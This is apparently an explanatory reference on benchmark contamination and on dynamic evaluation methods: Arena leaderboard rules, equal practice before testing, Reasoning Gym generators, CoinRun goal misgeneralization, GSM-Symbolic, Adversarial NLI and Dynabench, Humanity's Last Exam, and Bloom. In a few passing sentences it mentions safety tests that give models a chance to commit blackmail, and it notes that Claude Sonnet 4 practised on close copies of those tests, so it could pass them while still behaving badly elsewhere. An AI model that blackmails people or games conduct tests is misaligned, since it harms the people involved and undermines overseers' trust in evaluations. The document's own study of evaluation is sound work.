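The rules later became stricter. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) treated the score of every model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. To get a score on the leaderboard before its model was public, a developer had to confirm in writing that it would release the same model.

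Companies can still test several variants and see the results privately. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also let the site share conversations with developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to set a public limit on the number of variants, perhaps three at a time, and to publish every score, but it has done neither. New votes remove most of the luck from a published score, but the rules do little to stop companies from training on Arena's prompts or choosing the variant that suits its users best.

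### New questions from the same distribution

New questions prevent a model from recalling answers, but they still come from the same distribution as the old ones. If reliable dates show that the questions were written after the model's training data was collected, the exposed share *s* in the formula for a contaminated score is zero, and the score equals *p*, the model's accuracy on this kind of question. Training on thousands of old contest problems or Arena prompts can raise *p*. The higher score is then a correct estimate of how the model will do in next month's contest, but it may be a poor measure of how well the model would maintain a company's software.

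LiveCodeBench revealed this kind of narrow skill when it was new. A small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, a more thoroughly checked version of HumanEval, and beat Gemini Pro. On LiveCodeBench's easy problems, it scored only 26.3%, considerably below Gemini Pro. Harder questions alone would not have reversed the order. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in many fine-tuned open models and suspected that their developers had trained them too narrowly on HumanEval-style exercises. Contest problems could reveal this because they differed from those exercises, an advantage they lose as developers train on more of them.

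The mix of prompts on Arena changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats, where prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding. But a company that receives many recent prompts can adapt to such changes sooner than its rivals.

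Changing prompts also make it harder to compare new models with retired ones. In a simulation of four models, Singh and colleagues gradually switched from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because its old results still counted but it had no results on the new tasks.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose letting every model practise for the test instead of trying to prevent practice. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers of later Games did not ban altitude training, and it became available to any athlete.

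As described at the start of this reference, fine-tuning all the models on the same relevant examples removed the lead of those trained after November 2023. To estimate that lead, the researchers fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*,

where *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of a guess. *N* is 1 for later models and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the later models' lead at equal computing power.

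The researchers then tried to create such a lead deliberately. They gave some of the earlier models practice, and these models led the same models without practice by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the later models' leads of 7 and 19 points. When the researchers gave both groups further practice, each difference shrank to 0.6 points. This is strong evidence that practice can produce a lead of the observed size and that equal practice can remove it.

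Practice questions from a different subject can also narrow the gap between earlier and later models. On multiple-choice versions of the science suite ARC and the common-sense suite HellaSwag, later models led earlier ones by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Training all the models on the multiple-choice questions prepared for MMLU reduced those leads to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

Equal practice did not remove the real differences between models. Those with more pretraining computation still scored higher, and the fitted curve explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. But the apparent superiority of particular families disappeared. Before practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 and much better than the older Pythia models, which scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families improved with pretraining computation in much the same way.

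The results are consistent with later models being better in practice. Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of pretraining computation, and it takes far less computation to run because it has about a ninth as many parameters.

One difficulty is finding suitable practice questions for each test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces them with reinforcement learning at test time. Before this training, the same models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics suite. Afterwards, the rankings agreed much better, as one would expect if both suites measure mathematical ability and the models had merely been more familiar with one of them. Practising during a test might fit a model to that test's questions, so the researchers also checked the method on held-out questions.

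Equal practice is most useful for choosing a model to develop further. Someone who plans to fine-tune an open model for legal work should care how well it does after training, not how much exam practice it has already had. The method does not measure how a released model will perform for someone who uses it without further training. It also requires access that many commercial developers don't give outsiders, and it may not remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the test answers.

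Having every model practise first also doesn't work for tests of conduct. Practising mathematics shows what a model can learn to do, but testers who give a model the chance to commit blackmail want to know what it does without practice. If every model practised on close copies of Anthropic's blackmail tests, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, all of them would probably look safe on those tests, even any that still behave badly elsewhere.

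## Reasoning Gym: one question generator for training and evaluation

Reasoning Gym, released in May 2025, is a public library of more than 100 programs that write questions and work out the answers. Such a program can produce thousands of questions in seconds, while LiveCodeBench has to wait for the next programming contest to get new ones. Reasoning Gym's builders offer it for both training and testing models, so a developer can train on exactly the question distribution that a tester will use.

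### One template and its 777,483 questions

In procedural generation, a program fills a question template with randomly chosen numbers, names or structures and computes the answer. One example in *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) uses complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The program draws two complex numbers whose parts lie between −10 and 10, then picks addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. One resulting question is to subtract −5 + 2*i* from 7 − 7*i*, which gives 12 − 9*i*.

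The parts here are always whole numbers, and each has 21 possible values. Two complex numbers have four parts, so there are 21⁴ = 194,481 pairs. With four operations, that makes 777,924 questions, or 777,483 without the divisions by zero.

A model needs only four rules to answer all of them. The rule for multiplication, for example, is

(*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*) = (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*.

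The library's hard setting widens the range to between −100 and 100. This increases the number of questions more than 8,000-fold, to about 6.5 billion, but adds no new rule.

Generating more questions from the same templates also adds less precision than it seems to. Suppose a tester generates 50 questions from each of 100 templates and a model answers 80% correctly. For 5,000 unrelated questions, the standard error would be 0.57 points. But a model that solves one version of a problem will usually solve the others. If ρ is the correlation between answers to two questions from the same template, the standard error is larger by a factor of

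√(1 + 49ρ).

With ρ = 0.5 it is 2.9 points, about the same as for 196 unrelated questions. To learn how the model would do on new templates, the tester needs more templates rather than more versions of the old ones. Anthropic's 52,000 honeypot prompts had the same weakness.

### What the library contains

Stojanovski and colleagues group the generators into ten families. The largest are algorithms, with 32 generators, and games, with 18. Others include arithmetic, algebra, geometry, graphs and logic. Each generator has settings for difficulty, such as the size of a matrix or the number of empty squares in a sudoku. A program marks the answers, and the marks can serve as rewards in training or as test scores.

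On the hard settings in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5%, and Llama 4 Maverick, the best tested model without special training in reasoning, scored 41.5%. Both models are now old.

A mistake in a template can affect every question it produces. In a published example of a path-finding task, the question tells the model first to list the moves and later to find the length of the path, but the stored answer is the list of moves. Since the code is public, anyone can find and correct such a mistake.

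### Transfer within and between families

Stojanovski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on several tasks from one family. They then tested it on a held-out task from the same family. In other experiments, they tested it on tasks from other families. The table shows some of the results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
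| Algebra | New algebra task | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Algorithms | New algorithms task | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | New arithmetic task | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Games | New game | 0% | 3.3% |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Training helped in most cases, but some of the gains were very small. Each test within a family had only 50 problems, so the improvement in games amounted to fewer than two problems.

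Surprisingly, the largest gains were between families. The two sets of experiments used different test tasks, so their gains are not directly comparable. Training also rewarded the model for putting its answer in the required format. The reported scores count only correct answers, but a checker may be unable to find an answer in the wrong format, so learning the format could have raised scores in every family. The families are also not entirely separate. One list in the paper puts prime factorisation under algorithms, and another puts it under arithmetic.

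The researchers also trained two models on the library's mathematical tasks and tested them on older suites. On MATH, the Qwen model's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, both gained half a point, less than the standard error. Qwen's gain on MATH is hard to interpret because other Qwen2.5 models had memorised many MATH problems. Llama's gain is less open to this doubt, but it could be due to chance.

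### Four ways to separate training from testing

A tester can use the same library for training and testing and still keep the test questions separate from the training questions. The table lists four ways to do this, from the weakest separation to the strongest, for a model trained on complex-number arithmetic with real and imaginary parts between −10 and 10.

| What differs | Test | What a good score would show |
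|---|---|---|
| Random seed | New questions with parts between −10 and 10 | The model can do this exercise with small numbers, or remembers the answers |
| Difficulty range | Parts between −100 and 100 | The model's method also works for larger numbers |
| Template | Multiplying polynomials | The model can use related algebra in another kind of problem |
| Task family | Finding a path through a grid | The model has a skill that has little to do with algebra |

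For the last two, the tester also needs the model's score from before the training. Without that, the tester can tell from a good score that the model has the skill, but not whether the skill came from practising complex arithmetic.

The same seed always produces the same questions, but a different seed can still repeat some of them. The complex-number generator produces addition or subtraction questions 80% of the time, so about 16% of new test questions would be repeats after 100,000 training questions, and about 78% after a million.

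Even without repeats, a model needs to train on enough questions before it can handle new ones. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used the video game CoinRun to measure how many. An agent starts on the left and must reach a coin on the right without hitting an obstacle. Each seed produces one level. The table shows how often agents with the better of two standard network designs got the coin.

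| Levels used in training | Success on those levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels was almost perfect on them but failed a third of the new ones. Mazes required far more training levels to close this gap. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap did not close until the training set reached 128,000 mazes.

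A follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), introduced Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. When the researchers always presented the levels in the same order, agents got through the first several in most games. Randomizing the order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the games.

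These experiments are good evidence that many random levels prevent an agent from memorising particular ones. But the levels may all share a feature that makes a wrong method work. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that when the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. Varying the coin's position a little helped more than training on a huge number of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

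Language models can also learn a wrong method that works on one generator's problems. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote two generators for the same set of logic problems, in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. One generator drew the facts and rules first and then computed what followed. The other first set which statements were true and then drew rules to fit. Both could produce any problem in the set, but with different probabilities.

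The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on problems from the rules-first generator. It scored 95.5% on new problems from that generator that needed six steps of reasoning, but only 57.3% on six-step problems from the other generator, where guessing would score about 50%. The researchers found that simple features of the problems partly predicted the answer. For example, a statement in a rules-first problem was more likely to be true when the problem had more rules. A test that changed only the seed would have missed this failure, because the new questions would have contained the same clues.

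**Different difficulty ranges.** Training a model on easy problems and testing it on harder ones can reveal a method that works only on small problems. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built 40 generators of mathematics problems and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on easy ones. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on new easy problems and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at the fifth level of difficulty stayed at 3%, even when the training covered the first four levels.

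Sun and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of skills separately, then tested it on problems from different templates that required both skills. In one case, the model practised finding the roots of polynomials and the greatest common divisor of whole numbers, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training greatly improved the separate skills, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to the combined problems.

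A problem can also look familiar but need a new method. The model might practise counting the five-letter words that can be made from three *c*s, two *a*s and two *t*s by going through the cases. It might then be tested on counting the words of length *n* that can be made from three letters, using each letter at most *n* − 1 times. The quick solution is to count all 3*ⁿ* words and subtract the three that use only one letter, giving 3*ⁿ* − 3. On problems like this, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings after training. The untrained model did unusually well on test problems about finding the rank of a matrix, and training made it worse at them.

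**Different task families.** If a model scored higher on grid paths after training on algebra, that would be evidence of broad improvement, unless the model had only learned the answer format. The four splits are ordered by how much the training and test questions usually have in common. This order does not predict the size of the gain, since training on one Reasoning Gym family can produce large gains on another. The most important factor is whether the test requires a different method, and a test from a different family may not.

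### School problems with new names and numbers

A generator can also show whether a model depends on the wording or numbers of a known test. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) turned 100 test questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. The score of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions, and that of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

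The researchers suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the 5,000 new questions make it seem, because there were only 100 original questions. A score of 87% on those 100 has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Most of the 25 models did better on the originals, but they all answered the same 100, which may have been slightly easier than the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of critics who prefer a different statistical test.

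Adding steps to the problems had a larger effect. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the hardest also gives a 25% discount on bills above $10. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 79.1% on problems without such additions, 68.1% with one and 41.8% with two. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0%, so even in 2024 longer problems were not an obstacle for every model. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small, lowered o1-preview's score to 77.4%.

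Newer models are much less sensitive to changed names and numbers in school problems. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 97.9% on 1,000 original problems and 96.6% on their altered versions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 100 GSM8K problems that were reworded, reformatted and padded. The stronger models mostly handled these changes, but all four did badly when the text included conflicting instructions or the problem rested on an impossible premise. These are weaknesses, but following a misleading instruction is a different failure from being unable to do the arithmetic.

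Models still show larger drops on other material. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the output of short programs from a public suite with 99.12% accuracy, but lost 19.52 points when the researchers changed the inputs. Four other models did better on the changed inputs, so these were probably not much harder in general, and familiarity with the originals may explain part of GPT-5.2's loss. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), distorting the text of AIME competition problems lowered scores by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. All the models coped relatively well with substituted words, so the large losses reflect trouble reading strange text more than memorised mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that rewording one competition problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from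 100% to 60%, but the problem was chosen to illustrate a drop. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Whether generated questions can be contaminated

Some of Reasoning Gym's generators can repeat questions, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that the library removes concerns about memorisation because "no two generated instances are identical". The prime factorisation generator draws a number from 2 to 1,000 by default, so it can produce only 999 different questions. If every number is equally likely, a set of 38 questions will probably contain a repeat, and 5,000 training questions will cover more than 99% of the 999.

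Generated questions can also enter training data after somebody publishes them. Mirzadeh and colleagues put their GSM-Symbolic templates and generated questions online, so a later model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 could have trained on the altered problems as well as the originals. If it did, the 1.3-point drop understates how much the model relies on familiar questions. Kutakh describes the GSM-Symbolic problems as never having been on the internet, but that stopped being true when they were published.

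A developer can also run the generator to produce training problems. Reasoning Gym includes a generator for GSM-Symbolic problems, so developers can now train models on a test designed to reveal familiarity with GSM8K. Generators for training are common. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a broad collection of them for language models, and *TRON* (2026) adds 520 that produce visual problems.

A generator with public code can still be useful for testing, because a tester can choose a new seed after the developer has finished the model. On the hard setting for complex numbers, a million training questions would cover only about 0.015% of the possible ones, so the model could hardly have memorised the test. With 10,000 questions from this template, the standard error of the score would be at most half a percentage point. Every developer also has the same access to the practice material, though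 some may use it more than others. Arena, by contrast, gives companies different shares of its prompts.

As with new contest problems, an accurate score on this exercise would be poor evidence of general reasoning, because a developer can train on the exercise without limit. The tester controls the seed, but only the developer knows which difficulty ranges, templates and families went into training. A tester who wants one of the stronger splits has to rely on the developer's records or write new templates and keep them private until after the test, because developers can train on them once they are public.

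Making the questions harder keeps the leading models from all reaching 100%, and it can reveal a method that fails on larger problems. But a developer can also raise the difficulty in the same way during training. Stojanovski and colleagues did this while training a model to spell words backwards. They started with three-letter words and added a letter whenever the model's performance passed 70%. This model learned faster and finished with better performance than one that practised on all lengths from the start.

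Harder questions may also mainly be longer. Reasoning Gym's hard setting for reading a matrix in a spiral goes up to 50 rows and 50 columns, so the model has to copy out up to 2,500 numbers. The method is the same as for a 3 × 3 matrix, so a failure may show only that the model lost its place. A model that can run code needs only a short program for either size. Raising the difficulty changes the numbers the generator draws, but somebody has to write a new template to produce a question that needs a new method.

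## Dynabench: people write new questions against each new model

Dynabench, a web platform from Facebook's AI researchers and several universities, used people instead of programs to write new questions. Writers looked for questions that a leading model got wrong, researchers trained a better model on some of them, and the writers then started again with the better model. This keeps the questions hard as models improve, but it also makes the test's contents depend on one model's mistakes, which can make the test unfair.

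### How one round works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) developed the procedure in *Adversarial NLI*, a project that Dynabench later continued. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One passage mentioned the assassination of a Mexican journalist. A writer wrote that another person had "laid waste to" him, which is correct, but the model answered "neither".

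Each round had four steps:

1. A writer gets a passage and one of the three answers, and writes a statement for which that answer is right. The writer sees the model's prediction at once and keeps trying until the model is wrong, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
2. Two other people check each statement that fooled the model, and a third settles disagreements.
3. The researchers set aside some of the checked statements as a test.
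4. They train a new model on the remaining statements and on older data, and the next round's writers work against that model.

The researchers must set the test aside before they train the new model, because questions set aside afterwards would not be independent of training. Nie and colleagues also kept a second group of checked statements as a validation set for choosing the next model's settings.

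As a further precaution, some writers contributed only to the test, so that a model could not gain on their statements by learning the habits of the people who wrote its training data. The paper calls the resulting difference negligible, but the scores suggest that familiarity with particular writers may explain a few points of a model's improvement after training. Before training on any of the new statements, the model RoBERTa scored 33.7% on the reserved writers' statements and 32.8% on the whole test. After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% and 53.7%.

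### The three rounds of Adversarial NLI

People first wrote questions against BERT, and later against several copies of the stronger RoBERTa. Both models are very small and old by 2026 standards.

| Round | Model to fool | Training statements | Test statements | Statements that fooled the model and passed checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
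| 3 | RoBERTa | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell again, to 6.9%. Writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the other two. Some of this extra difficulty came from the change to a stronger kind of model, so training on the writers' statements can't account for all of it.

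The next table gives accuracy on each round's test, where guessing would score 33%. XLNet is a third model, which no writer had tried to fool.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training data | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| BERT, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| BERT, also trained on all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
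| XLNet, trained on all three rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

BERT scored zero on the first test because that test consists entirely of statements it had got wrong. Its scores on the third round are more informative. After training on statements from the first two rounds, BERT did no better than guessing on the third. It clearly improved only after training on statements from the third round itself, so the writers had evidently found something new to test.

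### What Dynabench added

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) opened the method to anyone with a web browser, starting with four tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. It proposed the share of people's questions that fool a model as a measure of progress in its own right. This share can keep falling as models improve, but it also depends on how skilled and persistent the writers are.

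The hate speech project gave the most encouraging result. Trained analysts wrote questions against four successive models, and the last model scored 94% on HateCheck, a suite of diagnostic tests created outside this process. The improvement was therefore not limited to the kinds of question the analysts had been writing.

Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an Adversarial NLI statement at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets. They expected costs to rise as models became harder to fool, but thought the tests might also last longer.

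Old and new scores are hard to compare when the questions change. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the platform so that developers could upload a model instead of reporting their own scores. Dynabench could then run the model and measure its accuracy, speed and memory use. Because the platform has the uploaded models, testers can score old ones on new questions. *Dynatask* (2022) added a framework for setting up new tasks.

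### Twenty rounds instead of three

Three rounds are too few to show whether training on adversarial questions, which are written to fool a model, works better in the long run. An earlier paper, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), gave reason to doubt it. Question writers were randomly assigned to work with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources.

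In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds, using only ten passages and two possible answers to keep the cost down. One group of writers worked without a model, a second worked against a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third worked against one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, for a total of 11,000 per group, of which about 7,000 passed checking.

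For the test, the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages without trying to fool any model. This makes the test a fairer comparison than one drawn from any single group's statements.

For the first four rounds, ordinary statements were better training data than adversarial ones. After that, their benefit levelled off while the adversarial statements continued to help. By the end, the model trained on adversarial statements written against a changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. It scored 84.4%, which implies that the other scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

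Wallace and colleagues found that the adversarial statements were longer and more varied, and contained fewer accidental clues to the answer. Each cost about twice as much as an ordinary statement, but the researchers judged the extra cost worthwhile because buying more ordinary statements had almost stopped helping.

Two other results limit this finding. The researchers also trained ALBERT, a model that no writer had tried to fool. It scored 85.8% after training on the adversarial statements and 83.1% after training on the ordinary ones, about half the advantage seen with RoBERTa, so some of the benefit may have been specific to the kind of model the writers worked against. On two tests with other passages, all the RoBERTa models did about equally well, including the one the researchers had started from, so the twenty rounds had improved the models on the ten passages but not at inference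 in general.

### Why the loop can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether such a loop can be relied on to keep producing better models. Their assumptions are generous:

- Some model could answer every question correctly.
- In each round, developers train a model whose error rate on that round's training questions is at most ε.
- Writers find all of that model's errors among the possible questions.
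- The next round's training gives equal weight to the original questions and to the errors of each earlier model.

The result is a majority vote among all the models trained so far. This helps if different models fail on different questions.

The first model fails at most a fraction ε of all questions. Half of the second model's training mixture consists of those errors. Its error on the whole mixture is at most ε, so it can fail at most 2ε of either half. The two models therefore share errors on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all questions. The third model's mixture has three parts, so it can fail at most 3ε of each. It shares at most 3ε² with the first model and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second. A vote of three is wrong only where at least two models fail, so its error is at most

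2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

If ε is 1%, the vote fails on at most 0.11% of questions. If ε is 10%, the formula gives 11%, which is no improvement on a single model.

More rounds may not help. Suppose ε is 10% and there are 800 equally likely questions. Each model fails 20 of them, always including question 1.

| Model | Questions it fails |
|---|---|
| First | 1 and 2–20 |
| Second | 1 and 21–39 |
| Third | 1 and 40–58 |

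The vote is right on questions 2 to 58, because only one model fails each of them, but it is wrong on question 1. The writers report question 1 every time, but it is only one of the 20 errors in each set, so it never makes up more than about 5% of a later training mixture. Developers who accept a 10% error rate can therefore leave it unsolved. Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote's error can stay at ε²/8, or 1 question in 800 here, for any number of rounds.

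This is a worst case, because a real team that saw the same question in every round would probably work on it specifically. So the researchers also simulated the loop with small networks on photographs and on language inference. The vote still made errors after 20 or more rounds, although a perfect solution existed. Runs whose early models resembled the bad example more closely tended to end with more errors.

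Wrong answer keys become more common when writers collect only the questions a model fails. Suppose 1,000 questions have two possible answers each, and 20 of them have random answer keys. Any model will fail about ten of those 20 by chance. If it also fails ten of the other 980, about half of the collected questions will be noise, although only 2% of the original questions were bad. Training on this collection puts far too much weight on questions that nobody can learn to answer. Having other people check the answers reduces the problem, as long as they agree.

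Shirali and colleagues also analyse a layered design. The first loop runs for three rounds, the resulting vote is treated as a single model, and people find its errors. A second loop starts from the original questions plus those errors, and a third adds the errors of the second vote. The final answer is a vote among the three loops' results.

The guaranteed error falls to 543ε³. With ε at 1%, this is 0.054%, about half the simple loop's 0.11%. When ε is above about 2%, the layered design gives a weaker guarantee than the simple loop. It takes nine rounds of training instead of three, and another layer would raise that to 27. The loops must run one after another, because people working on separate loops at the same time might find the same errors. For most teams, that would be a lot of organisation for a modest gain.

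### Whether the test is fair to other models

The theory is about whether the loop produces better models, but a test also has to rank models correctly. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that questions chosen because one model fails them are bad for this. Another model can rank first just by making different errors, without making fewer. The test also tends to leave out skills that the first model has mastered, even if other models lack them.

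Suppose model A fails 100 of 1,000 questions and model B fails 150, including 30 of the 100 that A fails. A scores higher overall, 90% to 85%. But on a test made only of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 70%.

Something like this happened in Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6.2 points on the first round, whose questions were written to fool BERT. It trailed XLNet by 1.8 and 3.9 points on the second and third rounds, whose questions were written to fool RoBERTa. The 6.2-point lead is about three standard errors, but luck could explain the other two differences. BERT's scores make the pattern more convincing, because BERT trailed RoBERTa by more than 16 points on the first round but was level or slightly ahead on the other two.

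Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, tested the objection on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They took four existing test suites and used a program to remove the questions that were easy for a chosen model. They did this for each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on every resulting test.

Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests. But apart from the weakest models, nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used a model of its own type, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. On one suite, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The filtered scores were so close together that a few questions could change the ranking.

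The filters also favoured questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be hard, but others are ambiguous or labelled with the wrong answer. Shirali and colleagues later predicted this concentration of noise. The evidence applies less directly to Dynabench, where people wrote new questions and others checked them. Phang and colleagues had too few datasets built this way to draw a firm conclusion.

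Kiela and colleagues replied to most of these objections. Question writers can work against several models with different designs, as they did in Dynabench's fourth round of language inference. Testers can score models on every round, not just the latest, and on good fixed test suites. They can also mix in questions that weren't written to fool a model.

Writing questions against several models solves part of the problem. If the test contains every question that A or B fails, it has 220 questions, and A correctly ranks above B, with 55% to 32%. But a third model, C, which the writers did not target, might fail 200 of the original 1,000 questions and only 60 of these 220. C would then score 73% and come first, although it is the worst of the three. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot account for future models, and hope that a varied group of current ones will be close enough. Phang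 and colleagues add that using several models would not stop ambiguous questions from accumulating.

Bowman and Dahl suggest that adversarial writers would be better used to measure how hard each of several models is to fool. Every model then faces people looking for its own weaknesses, and none has an advantage because the questions were written against other models. This takes more work, because the writers have to start again for every model, but it is the only one of these remedies that treats new and old models alike.

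### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same filter a single time, to much harder questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions on more than a hundred subjects, for prizes of up to $5,000 and the chance of co-authorship. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter and went to expert reviewers. The public test contains 2,500 questions.

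The filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. It removes easy questions but lets through nearly all those with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer is counted as having failed. Suppose 2% of the writers' 70,000 attempts had a wrong key. Those 1,400 questions would make up about 11% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The reviewers, who had graduate degrees in their fields, checked the questions in two rounds, and the organisers invited corrections from the public after release.

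In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed on those and failed all the others could score nearly 5%, which is more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored.

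The researchers also asked each model how confident it was. Confidence differed from accuracy by 73 to 89 percentage points on their measure, which they interpret as a sign that models make up answers. The filter may have caused part of this gap. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. A filter that keeps only its failures leaves 200 questions on which it was 80% confident and always wrong. The effect should be weaker for models that the organisers did not use in the filter, but it may not disappear, because models often share errors.

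Phan and colleagues thought that a model could plausibly score above 50% by the end of 2025. Their published scores are now nearly two years old and don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was saturated less than two years after its release. The 2,500 questions are also public, so newer models may have trained on them. The organisers kept a private set of questions to check for this.

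## Bloom and R-Zero: AI systems that write the questions

Writing and checking one short statement for Adversarial NLI cost about a dollar. AI agents can now build much more elaborate questions for less. In *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), they produced software engineering tasks, with the environments needed to run them, in an average of 36 minutes and for $0.79 each. Researchers use such question generators to test models and to train them. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, writes tests of how models behave. R-Zero, from researchers at Tencent and three American universities, writes training questions for the model that will answer them.

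### How Bloom builds a test

Tests of AI behaviour take a long time to write and may not stay useful. Anthropic explains in its announcement of Bloom that tests can "contaminate" the training data of new models, or models can improve until a test no longer measures what its builders wanted to know. Bloom generates tests from a description of a behaviour, so researchers can create a new one whenever they need it.

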